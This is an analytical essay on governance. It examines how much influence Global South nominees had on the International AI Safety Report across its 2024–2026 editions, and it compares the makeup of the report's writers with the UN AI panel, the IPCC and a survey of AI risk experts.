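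The nominees may have had a say in the rules. On its page for the first full edition, the UK government says the Chair and the panel agreed the rules. But it announced the panel and the rules on the same day in February 2024, so most nominees can't have had long to negotiate. In that announcement, it credited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments, but the 2024 rules don't require the safety report's organisers to do so.

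### "Technical feedback only"

The 2024 rules formally expired with the first full edition, but they seem to have stayed in use for at least part of the work on the second. In July 2025, the UK government's page for the panel mentioned the coming second edition and still described the original rules, including the option of noting dissent. The project has since moved to its own website, where the organisers may have published a later version of the rules.

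By November 2025 the organisers were describing the panel's job more narrowly. According to the second key update, the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the February 2026 edition repeats the phrase. The contributor list in the January 2025 edition does not include it.

The change may be purely diplomatic. Both documents state in the next sentence that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. That seems meant to assure governments that nobody will hold them to the contents, and it wouldn't affect what nominees did with a draft. Or "only" may mark a real loss of influence, because in 2024 the panel had also helped to set the scope.

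The diplomatic explanation seems more likely. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the 2026 edition still listed shaping the scope as one of the panel's tasks. The edition itself is inconsistent about the panel's role. Its introduction includes the nominees in a "writing team" of over 100 experts, which is hard to reconcile with their giving only technical feedback.

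### A smaller share of the voices

Each edition's panel had 12 nominees from the Global South, but the number of other people advising the writers grew. The table includes everyone credited in the contributor lists or acknowledgements with advice or comments on a draft, and counts each reviewing organisation once.

| Edition | Nominees | Senior advisers | Outside reviewers | Total | Global South nominees' share |
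|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 32 | 26 | 8 | 66 | 18% |
| January 2025 | 33 | 32 | 40 | 105 | 11% |
| February 2026 | 32 | 24 | 119 | 175 | 7% |

Under the income definition, the shares are 17%, 10% and 6%.

These are shares of people and organisations, not of comments, and a nominee who meets the Chair is more likely to be heard than someone who reads one section. Still, a Global South nominee was competing with far more people and organisations in 2026 than in 2024. The interim report had few outside reviewers because Bengio had left out companies to avoid conflicts of interest and had consulted only a handful of civil society groups. All five organisations the report thanks were based in the UK. Bengio then invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next edition.

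So the interim report may have been the nominees' best opportunity, but it also gave them the least time. The UK announced the panel on February 1, 2024, and Mila was advertising for section writers by February 16. Unless nominees had been involved before the announcement, they had only a few weeks to influence the choice of subjects before drafting began in March.

### The Irish objections

Bengio's interim report has a page headed "Differing views", near the end, with two notes. Both are from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee.

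First, Seoighe found the report's tone excessively negative. The report acknowledged that the future of AI is not fixed, but he worried that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take the report less seriously.

The second is Seoighe's request that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the flow of information, and cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone builds a system, and called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

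None of the 12 nominees from the Global South had a dissenting note printed. Neither full edition has a "Differing views" section in its table of contents, although the rules also allow dissent in footnotes. Contributors to both editions acknowledge that they disagree on some points, but don't say who disagrees about what.

This silence does not necessarily mean agreement. The United States declined to sign the 2026 edition, according to Bengio, yet the edition contains no American objection or explanation. Nominees from the Global South may have been satisfied, or they may have been too busy to read a near-final draft closely. Some may also have found a printed note too awkward. Each of Seoighe's notes appears under his name and country, and a ministry official might need permission for something that looks so much like a government complaint, whereas it is easier to send the Secretariat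 a private comment.

Seoighe's notes also contain the only requests from a nominee that readers can compare with what came later. The results were mixed. The UK government printed a statement near the front of the January 2025 edition that AI is helpful in most applications most of the time. The equivalent page of the interim report has no such statement. The addition would partly answer the complaint about tone, but others may well have made the same complaint.

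The request about human rights was less successful. Neither later edition has a section on human rights assessments, and the 2026 edition explicitly leaves human rights to other bodies. The report moved further from what the nominee had asked for, even though he had put his objection on the record.

### What the organisers credited to the panel

The strongest official evidence of influence is a sentence in Bengio's foreword to the interim report. Bengio, who chaired the panel's meetings, thanks the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope and later providing feedback on the full draft", and adds that its members broadened and strengthened the report.

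But the sentence covers all 32 nominees and doesn't name a person, a country or a change. People writing forewords also tend to be generous with their thanks. The sentence is good evidence that the panel as a whole did something useful, but much weaker evidence that its 12 members from the Global South did.

In the next edition, the UK government's of January 2025, Bengio is more specific about what changed but says less about the panel's part in it. He lists greater scientific rigour, new material on open-weight models (which anyone can download) and a clearer account of evidence gaps for policymakers. None of these changes is particularly about the Global South, and he credits them to the contributing experts in general. He thanks companies and civil society groups for making the report more comprehensive, and thanks the panel in the same line as the writers and senior advisers.

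The UK government's claim that there was no government influence over the first edition is some evidence that the nominees did not change it, but the claim is too broad to be conclusive.

### What it would take to credit a nominee

Three conditions would make a good case that a nominee caused a change:

- The nominee asked for it before it appeared.
- The draft at the time did not already contain it.
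- The writers would probably not have made the change without the request.

The panel's comments would show whether the first condition holds, and the drafts would show whether the second does. No edition includes the comments or the drafts, although one principle in the 2024 rules is that the process should be "open and publicly known". Deciding whether the third condition holds always takes some judgment, but written replies to the comments would help. A reply such as "we missed this study and have added it" would leave little doubt that it holds.

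Without these records, outsiders cannot tell how many comments the Global South's nominees sent, how many the writers accepted, or whether all 12 nominees sent any. Deletions are even harder to detect. If Nigeria's nominee persuaded the writers to cut a misleading paragraph about Nigeria, the cut would improve the report but leave no trace in the published text.

The printed editions show which subjects gained or lost space. The page counts below are approximate and come from the tables of contents.

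| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI divide | Under 2 pages | 4 pages | No section |
| Bias and fairness | 5 pages | 8 pages | No section |
| Environment | 1 page | 11 pages | No section |
| Main text, from introduction to conclusion | 70 pages | 190 pages | 130 pages |

### The global AI divide

If nominees from the Global South changed anything, it was most likely the section on the AI divide. Bengio's interim report already had such a section, which described how AI research was concentrated in a few Western countries and China, and how power cuts, poor internet access and the cost of chips kept other countries out. It also covered the low-paid workers in poorer countries who label data and moderate content for technology companies.

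In a closing note to that report, Bengio wrote that he would like the next edition to say more about the divide, which he said keeps people around the world from benefiting equally from AI. He wrote something similar about the environment.

Bengio kept his promise about the environment more fully than his promise about the AI divide. The environment's share of the report roughly quadrupled. The section on the divide at least doubled in length, but its share hardly changed because the main text nearly tripled. The UK government's January 2025 edition also changed that section's title from "Global AI Divide" to "Global AI R&D divide". The section is mostly about who can develop AI, although Bengio's note had been about who benefits from it.

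Some of the new material is about countries with seats on the panel. The section mentions a 263% rise in India's concentration of skilled AI workers since 2016, a $1 billion Microsoft initiative in Kenya, and the billions of dollars Nigeria would need for electricity grids and internet networks. It also explains that visa rules and costs keep researchers from poorer countries away from major conferences, which a nominee in Chennai or Abuja might know from experience.

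These examples are weak evidence that the nominees influenced the section. It also mentions Malaysia, which has no seat, and the writing team already included Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who studies AI in the Global South and worked on both editions that had the section. The lists don't show who wrote the section, but a writer with that background wouldn't have needed a nominee to suggest Kenya or Nigeria.

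Bengio had also announced the expansion in advance, so it would probably have happened even if every Global South nominee had said nothing about the second draft. It is harder to tell why he announced it. The panel had already commented on the report for which he wrote his note, so nominees may have complained that the section was too short. They may also have asked for the subject earlier, when the panel was advising on scope. But the Bletchley declaration had already mentioned the digital divide, and there was plenty of research on it. The printed text would look much the same whether a Global South nominee had caused the section, enlarged it or had nothing to do with it.

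### Bias and languages

The section on bias in the UK government's January 2025 edition has several examples from outside rich countries. One is an AI model for expectant mothers in rural Malawi that would not work as intended because its training data came from mothers in urban Canada. The section also covers new datasets for African sign languages and the lack of research on bias related to tribe and caste.

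Malawi has no nominee, and a well-read specialist in bias could have found all of these subjects. Vidushi Marda, one of the edition's senior advisers, has studied machine learning in India, so caste could have come up without India's nominee raising it.

The closest match between a known comment and a printed sentence comes from New Zealand, which is outside the Global South. The country's AI Forum told the organisers that datasets represent Māori and other indigenous peoples poorly. The printed section includes the point that training data leaves out oral traditions and cultures that haven't been digitised, which may harm indigenous communities. This match meets the first condition for crediting the forum but not the second, because the draft it reviewed may already have contained the sentence. The forum still has a better documented claim to a sentence in the report than any of the 12 nominees,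 but only because it published an account of its comments.

Bengio and colleagues dropped the section on bias from the 2026 edition but kept the part about languages, moving it to the section on what AI can currently do. They cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US but only 12% of questions about Ethiopia. Another study, of 83 languages, found that models performed much worse in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. Models also recall facts about poorer countries less accurately, and most of the tests developers use are in English.

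The edition gives prominence to worse performance in languages with little digital presence, listing it as one of five limitations in its summary table of what AI can't yet do. Elsewhere, it gives an estimate that probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

A nominee may have saved the part about languages, since language is an obvious concern for governments in India, Nigeria or Indonesia. But the subject wasn't new, because the interim report's glossary already had an entry on differences between languages. It also fits in a section on capabilities, because a model that fails in Amharic is less capable than it looks in English. The section's writers, who included Tiancheng Hu of Cambridge, therefore had good reason to keep it without being asked.

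The same uncertainty applies to the 2026 introduction's caution that risks may take different forms across countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ. Panel members from the 29 countries may have asked for it, or the writers may have added it themselves to make the report useful in all of those countries.

### Why the scope narrowed

The biggest change between the editions was to drop subjects that matter a great deal to poorer countries. Bengio and colleagues restricted the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and gave three main reasons.

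The first reason was that policymakers find it hardest to act where the science is most uncertain, so a careful review helps them most there. The second was to avoid duplicating other work, especially that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The third was the project's origin, since the Bletchley declaration had singled out risks from frontier AI while also recognising broader concerns such as fairness and privacy.

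These are sensible reasons for a narrower report, but they apply to some of the dropped subjects better than others. The first edition's section on the AI divide found little evidence on what would reduce the divide, so the science there was thin too. The UN panel could not fill the gap immediately, because its members took up their posts only in 2026. The footnote on the change lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the omissions, but not the AI divide.

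Officials from two Global South countries on the panel soon expressed priorities that differed from the report's. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records a session at the India summit on February 20, 17 days after the second edition came out. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that AI safety should include bias and environmental harms, both of which the edition had put outside its scope. He also described the Global South as structurally excluded from safety discussions.

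Abhishek Singh, who leads India's government AI programme, credited the report with identifying the risks of frontier AI but added that "just identifying the risk is not sufficient". He wanted tools for dealing with these risks, starting with tests in languages other than English. He pointed out that India has 22 official languages and lacks the benchmarks to check how well models work in them.

Neither man was on the panel or described any attempt to change a draft. But their remarks suggest that at least two Global South governments would not have chosen the 2026 scope. If nominees from such governments had strongly influenced the choice of subjects, the AI divide or bias would probably have stayed in the report. This is the best evidence that the nominees' influence was limited, at least on the largest decisions.

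This isn't conclusive, because nobody has published what the nominees said while the scope was under discussion in 2025. Some may have preferred to leave the AI divide to the UN, where every developing country has a voice and the UK doesn't appoint the chair. Others may have objected without success. The panel didn't vote, and if it had, the 12 nominees could not have outvoted the other 20. Bengio had the final say.

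### The Indian minister's foreword

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote the last of the 2026 edition's three forewords, headed "Enabling equitable access to AI for all". He writes that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. He calls for fair access to computing power and data.

This is better understood as a political statement by the next summit's host than as a sign that India shaped the text. Ministers from host countries have written forewords for every edition, each time alongside a British minister: South Korea's in May 2024, France's in January 2025 and India's in February 2026. South Korea's minister also wrote about the different needs of developed and developing countries.

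Vaishnaw's priorities don't match the contents very well either. This edition dropped the section on the AI divide, in which unequal access to computing power was a main subject. He also lists concentration of power among the challenges the edition reviews, but the table of contents shows no section on it. If India's government had controlled the drafting, it would presumably have kept the section that dealt with its minister's main concern.

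### Balaraman Ravindran on another document

Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, India's nominee for all three editions, discussed AI safety at length in a podcast interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). The interview covers the India summit and what followed it, not the panel's work on the safety report, but it gives a good idea of what he might have wanted from a draft.

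Ravindran thinks that existential risk is the wrong place to start a conversation about AI in the Global South, where it could improve basic health care, education and public services. In his view, two obstacles to making AI safe there are that people don't yet understand what safety means in those settings and that they lack the tools and data to test for it. He also wants governments to think as much about enabling the use of AI as about regulating it.

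The 2026 edition only partly fits these views. Its pages on languages address the lack of suitable tests, but its focus on frontier risks is close to the emphasis he considered counterproductive for a summit in the Global South. He made these comments in June 2026, though, and may have seen no conflict, since a scientific review of frontier risks can be useful even to someone who wouldn't open a summit with them.

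The interview reveals more about how a Global South expert can influence an international text. Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. The group produced a guidance note on AI governance that 22 countries endorsed. He says the first draft borrowed principles from India's national guidelines, written by a committee he also chaired. The group then held several rounds of discussion. He recalls that the co-chairs debated the wording and mechanisms but never disagreed about the substance.

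This kind of testimony is missing for the safety report. It identifies an earlier Indian text, a person who carried its ideas into the new one, and the stage at which they entered. It is one participant's account of his own work, but anyone can check it by comparing the two documents.

Ravindran also had a much stronger position in that group because he chaired it and started from a draft based on his own committee's work. On the safety report, he was one of more than 30 people commenting on a text others had written.

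Several other nominees could give a similar account of the safety report. Crystal Rugege of Rwanda, Olubunmi Ajala of Nigeria, André de Carvalho of Brazil, Raquel Pezoa of Chile and Dominic Ligot of the Philippines would know what they asked for and what Bengio's team did about it. Even one comment, shown with the sentence it changed, would be better evidence than all the differences between the printed editions.

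## How the makeup compares with other expert bodies and with the pool of researchers

Of the 31 writers of the February 2026 edition with a listed employer, one (3%) worked at an institution in the Global South. The share is about 26% on the UN's new scientific panel on AI and 42% among the people writing the next climate assessment. Both groups are selected under written rules on geographic balance.

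A fairer comparison may be with the pool of people who could have written the report. In one large sample of AI risk experts, 79% of those with a known region came from North America or Europe. The writing team is even more concentrated in those regions.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Candidates had to commit to drafting as well as meetings and reviews, so their role is closer to that of the safety report's writers than to that of its government nominees.

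The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for "balanced geographic representation" and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or the same affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Negotiators seem to have strengthened the text between drafts. The founding paragraph of the UN's June 2025 draft did not mention geographic balance, but the same paragraph in the July 17 draft did.

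According to the UN's *FAQ*, an open call for the Independent International Scientific Panel in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two.

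The table counts the members on the United Nations list by nationality and by employer, using the UN's own regional groups.

| UN regional group | By nationality | By employer |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 24 |
| No listed employer | – | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

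"Western Europe and others" includes the US, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

The panel looks much less balanced by employer than by nationality. Nineteen of the 40 members (48%) are nationals of Global South countries, but only ten of the 38 with a listed employer (26%) work at institutions there. Under the income definition, the figures are 43% and 21%. The four-region share is 38% by nationality and 61% by employer.

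The Global South's share by employer could be anywhere from 18% to 31%, depending on how uncertain cases are classified. For example, Tuka Alhanai works at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, which counts here as Emirati. Maria Ressa counts under the Philippines for the news site Rappler but is also a professor at Columbia University. Awa Bousso Dramé runs a company, CoastGIS, whose country the list doesn't give, so counting it as African is a guess.

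The panel can have at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation, but this cap does not apply to the country where they work. Two members are American, while ten have American employers. Of the eight African members, five have employers based in North America or Europe, including Princeton, ETH Zürich and Microsoft.

The comparison with the safety report depends on whether people are counted by nationality or by employer. By nationality, the UN panel is close to evenly split between the Global South and everyone else, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for the safety report's writers. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University, who is on the UN panel and wrote for the safety report's interim and January 2025 editions, counts under the US in this report's tables and under Iran on the UN's list. By employer, where a direct comparison is possible, the UN panel's share from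 the Global South is still about eight times the safety report's.

The second edition would have met the affiliation part of the UN's rule, since no employer had more than two writers. The problem was that so many of the employers were in the same few countries.

Besides Bengio, the UN panel includes Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee for the safety report, and Teresa Ludermir, one of the report's senior advisers. The UN's choice suggests that the report's organisers already knew at least two people at Global South institutions who were qualified to draft such a text, though either may have been too busy or unwilling.

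### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The IPCC (2025) appointed 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees for its seventh assessment, due by late 2029. It said 51% of those appointed were from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44% in the previous cycle.

That figure isn't comparable with a count by employer. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted the same people by where they work and found 280 at institutions in the Global South, or 42%. The split by citizenship was even. Tandon's Global South includes all of Asia except Japan, so it covers countries such as South Korea and Israel that the main definition here excludes. Adding those two countries would raise the UN panel's 26% to 32% but leave the safety report's writers at 3%.

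British and American institutions have the most IPCC authors, as they do in the safety report. But their 59 and 55 authors together make up 17% of the IPCC total, compared with 74% of the safety report's 2026 writers. If the safety report had matched the IPCC's 42% share from the Global South, 13 of its 31 writers would have worked there.

The IPCC took decades to reach its current share of authors from the Global South. Its first assessment, in 1990, had around 100 authors, fewer than 20% of them from institutions in the Global South, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. *UN Climate Panel Recruits More Experts from Developing World* (Leonzon, 2010) reported that about 30% of the fifth assessment's authors were from the developing world. For a project that began in late 2023, the 1990 report is a fairer comparison than the seventh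 assessment, but even the 1990 share may have been several times the safety report's.

Subject matter also affects the share of authors from the Global South. Tandon found that, among the three groups writing the seventh assessment, the share is lowest in the group on physical science and highest in the one on impacts and adaptation. The 2026 safety report concentrates on frontier systems, which few institutions outside rich countries and China can afford to build, so one would expect it to have a lower share than a report on AI's effects on society.

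To become IPCC authors, scientists put themselves forward to an office in their government, or someone else nominates them, and the office sends a selection of names to the IPCC. Observer organisations can also nominate people. An elected bureau makes the final choice. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the bureau should aim for at least one author from a developing country in each team, and normally two or more, and must report to member governments on how well it met its aims. To meet the same minimum in each chapter, the 2026 safety report would have needed Kwan Yee Ng, its only writer from the Global South, to work on all of them.

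Probably the most important difference between the two systems is that a government's nominee can become an author in the IPCC but becomes an adviser in the safety report.

Experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a revised draft for at least eight more. The drafts stay confidential during the review. After the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website.

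Anyone can later look up a government's objection to an IPCC draft, the reply and the new wording, but the public has no such record of comments on the International AI Safety Report from national nominees, such as Kenya's.

Member governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and a full assessment takes five to seven years, by which time a report on frontier AI would be badly out of date. Publishing comments after the report is released would not delay it, although someone would have to record the replies properly.

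A balanced list of authors doesn't guarantee equal influence. *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a study of how the IPCC works, recounts participants saying that only half of an author team contributes meaningfully, then pausing to imply "you know which half". These may have been minority views, but they came from people with a strong say in writing the IPCC's rules. Adding ten writers from the Global South to the safety report would not achieve much if the leads gave them little to do.

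### The pool of AI risk experts

The writers' employers may reflect where people study AI risks. No census of these researchers exists, but a recent survey gives a rough idea of where they work. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions.

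The researchers recorded a region for 211 of the 272 people. The table shows how many of the 31 writers would come from each region, on average, if drawn at random from those 211.

| Region | Experts | Share of experts | Expected writers | Actual writers, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 43.1% | 13.4 | 13 |
| Europe | 76 | 36.0% | 11.2 | 17 |
| Asia | 17 | 8.1% | 2.5 | 1 |
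| Oceania | 15 | 7.1% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Middle East | 6 | 2.8% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 0.9% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0 |

Africa and Latin America together have 5 of the 211 experts, so the expected number of writers is

$$31 \times \frac{5}{211} \approx 0.7$$

The chance of drawing nobody from Africa or Latin America is $(206/211)^{31}$, or about 48%, so the absence of writers from these regions is unsurprising. Adding the writers who left after the first edition doesn't change this much. The two full editions had 48 different writers with a listed employer, and the chance of drawing nobody from either region in 48 draws is still 32%.

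The result is different for everyone outside North America and Europe. They make up 44 of the 211 experts, so the expected number is

$$31 \times \frac{44}{211} \approx 6.5$$

The actual number was one. Random draws would produce one or none only about 0.7% of the time. The January 2025 edition had two such writers out of 29. Random draws would produce about six on average, and two or fewer about 4% of the time.

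The shortfall comes from an excess of writers in Europe, which has 17, about six more than the pool predicts. Twelve of the 17 work for British employers, assuming Telic Research is British. North America has almost exactly the number the pool predicts.

### What the calculation can and can't show

These probabilities test whether the writers look like a random sample from one particular pool. They don't prove that anyone was biased, because the Chair didn't choose writers at random and wasn't supposed to. He needed people who knew specific subjects and had time to write. People also tend to recruit those they know, which makes clusters more likely than random selection would, even if nobody favors any country.

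The pool may be skewed. Saeri and colleagues found participants through professional networks, a public form, participants' suggestions, and a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals. They acknowledge that the sample doesn't perfectly represent the world's experts. The study's lead researchers work at MIT and the University of Queensland in Australia, which may be why the sample has more experts from Oceania than from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East combined.

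Without Oceania, the expected number of writers from outside North America and Europe falls to 4.6, and the chance of one or none rises to about 4%. If both writers without a listed employer worked outside the two regions, the total from outside would be three out of 33. With Oceania included, that would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The gap is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the 0.7% figure suggests.

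Other problems with the pool could bias the result in either direction. The study probably missed many researchers in China because its networks centre on English-speaking countries. A fuller count of them would make the writing team look even less typical. But the study also covered bias, privacy and environmental harm, which the 2026 edition left out. If specialists in frontier risks are more concentrated in North America and Europe than other experts, the expected number would be lower.

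The pool and the writers also overlap. At least five of the 2026 writers (Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Malcolm Murray, Jessica Newman and Ng) co-authored the Delphi study, and many of the study's co-authors took part in it as experts. This overlap makes the pool a more relevant comparison but a less independent one.

For Africa and Latin America, the test is almost useless as a check on the organisers, because a team would have no writers from either region whether it had made every effort to recruit there and failed or had never tried. The pool also reflects who had the money and training to become an AI risk expert. The two regions have more than a quarter of the world's people but 2.4% of this sample.

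Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe some of the causes, including the cost of computing power, the shortage of specialised teaching and the loss of researchers to better-paid jobs abroad. They use "Global Majority" to mean roughly the economically marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. A recruiter can't fix these causes in a few months, but a writing team that matches the existing pool of researchers will bring the same imbalance to the report.

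### Does a narrow team weaken the report?

The most detailed published assessment of the process came early, in August 2024. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group. It called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of risks from advanced AI.

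They also praised its writers as a diverse group from various institutions and regions. That description seems generous, since all but two of the writers worked in the four regions, though it may have referred to their backgrounds. Two of the paper's 24 authors also worked on the safety report. Ng was writing for it at the time, and Scott Singer joined the team for the 2026 edition.

Their criticism was about the process. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them high-income, and the UK had set the rules on its own and given the Chair full editorial control. They considered such limitations inevitable in a project so new and urgent.

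Pouget and colleagues argue that scientific assessments in general need more than rigour to persuade governments to accept their findings. Governments must also see a real range of perspectives represented. If they are right, a team with one writer from the Global South will struggle to persuade the governments in Jakarta or Nairobi, however good its work is.

The best reply is that a broader membership doesn't guarantee acceptance. The United States declined to sign the 2026 safety report, although people at American institutions did a great deal of the writing. It also objected to the UN panel, whose members come from all over the world. The Inquirer reported that an American representative complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen them and said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. But the US is only one government, with unusually strong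 views about international organisations, and its objections don't show that governments in the Global South are indifferent to who writes a report about them.

Critics of the UN panel have also found that geographic balance doesn't settle questions about independence. Tucker and colleagues point out that three high-income governments and a private fund that originated in technology wealth pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power.

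A narrow team might also miss harms that are more obvious elsewhere. In their chapter, Okolo and Raji criticise the AI summits for a "glaring absence" of leadership from the Global Majority, and argue that these countries should help to originate international agreements instead of joining after others have drafted them. One could apply the same principle to a scientific report, but they don't, and they give no verdict on who wrote the safety report.

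When they do cite the interim report, they use it as evidence that AI systems underrepresent the values, cultures and languages of the Global Majority. Chinasa Okolo helped write that report while working at an American think tank. So a team drawn almost entirely from institutions in rich countries did identify this harm, and the January 2025 edition covered it at greater length.

That answers the criticism well for the first two reports, but less convincingly for the third, which dropped the sections on bias and the AI divide. The writers and the Chair clearly knew about these problems, so the narrower scope reflected their priorities. A team with more people in Lagos or Delhi might have set different priorities, but the Chair would still have made the final decision.

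### Does a fast review have to be narrow?

The strongest defence of the writing team is that the organisers needed people who already knew the research and could start almost immediately. AI changes quickly, so a report that takes years would be of little use, and much of the important research appears outside peer-reviewed journals. Pouget and colleagues accept much of this, and warn that including more parties makes a process slower and its purpose less clear, and that no single process can meet every demand.

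They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with heavy involvement from governments, and independent scientists would produce a narrow annual one on advanced AI. The safety report now closely resembles the second. But they wanted the annual report to have "greater global inclusion" than the interim report, and the safety report's writers have become a less global group, as the four-region share has risen.

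Quotas also have drawbacks. In Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, critics of the UN's limit of two members per nationality warned that it could exclude world-class talent. That worry is reasonable for a technical subject in which a few countries employ most of the specialists. A strict limit of two writers per employer country would have removed 19 of the safety report's 31 writers in 2026.

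But getting a broader team doesn't require going that far. The Delphi study found 44 qualified people outside North America and Europe without a worldwide search, and the UN received applications from more than 140 countries in about five weeks. Many of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but the safety report would have needed only five or six good ones to match the expected number.

Geographic breadth can also help with the report's technical work. Pouget and colleagues note that keeping such a report current could mean using sources in many languages. A writer in Beijing or São Paulo may know of relevant work that colleagues in Oxford can't read.

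The need for speed explains the makeup of the interim report's team better than that of the later teams. Mila had to recruit the interim team within weeks, but the organisers had been running the project for more than a year when they chose 20 new writers for the second full edition.

### Do nominees and reviewers supply the missing breadth?

A third position is that it matters less who writes the report, because so many others comment on the draft, including the Global South's nominees, senior advisers and outside reviewers. Pouget and colleagues listed the panel's chance to give feedback and record dissent as one of the interim report's strengths.

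This breadth could correct some of a narrow team's mistakes, but comments are less good at supplying what the writers never thought to include. *Participant Diversity*, a chapter on the IPCC, distinguishes substantive reasons for having a diverse group of authors (roughly, that different people produce a better assessment) from instrumental ones (that governments are more likely to accept it). The advisory panel serves the instrumental purpose fairly well, since each government has someone who saw the draft, but it improves the assessment only if the writers act on what the nominees tell them.

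The IPCC has both authors from developing countries and a government review, and it publishes the review comments. The safety report relies on its reviewers for most of its geographic breadth but keeps their comments private. Publishing them would be the easiest way to test the claim that reviewers can substitute for authors, and the organisers could start with the editions already published.
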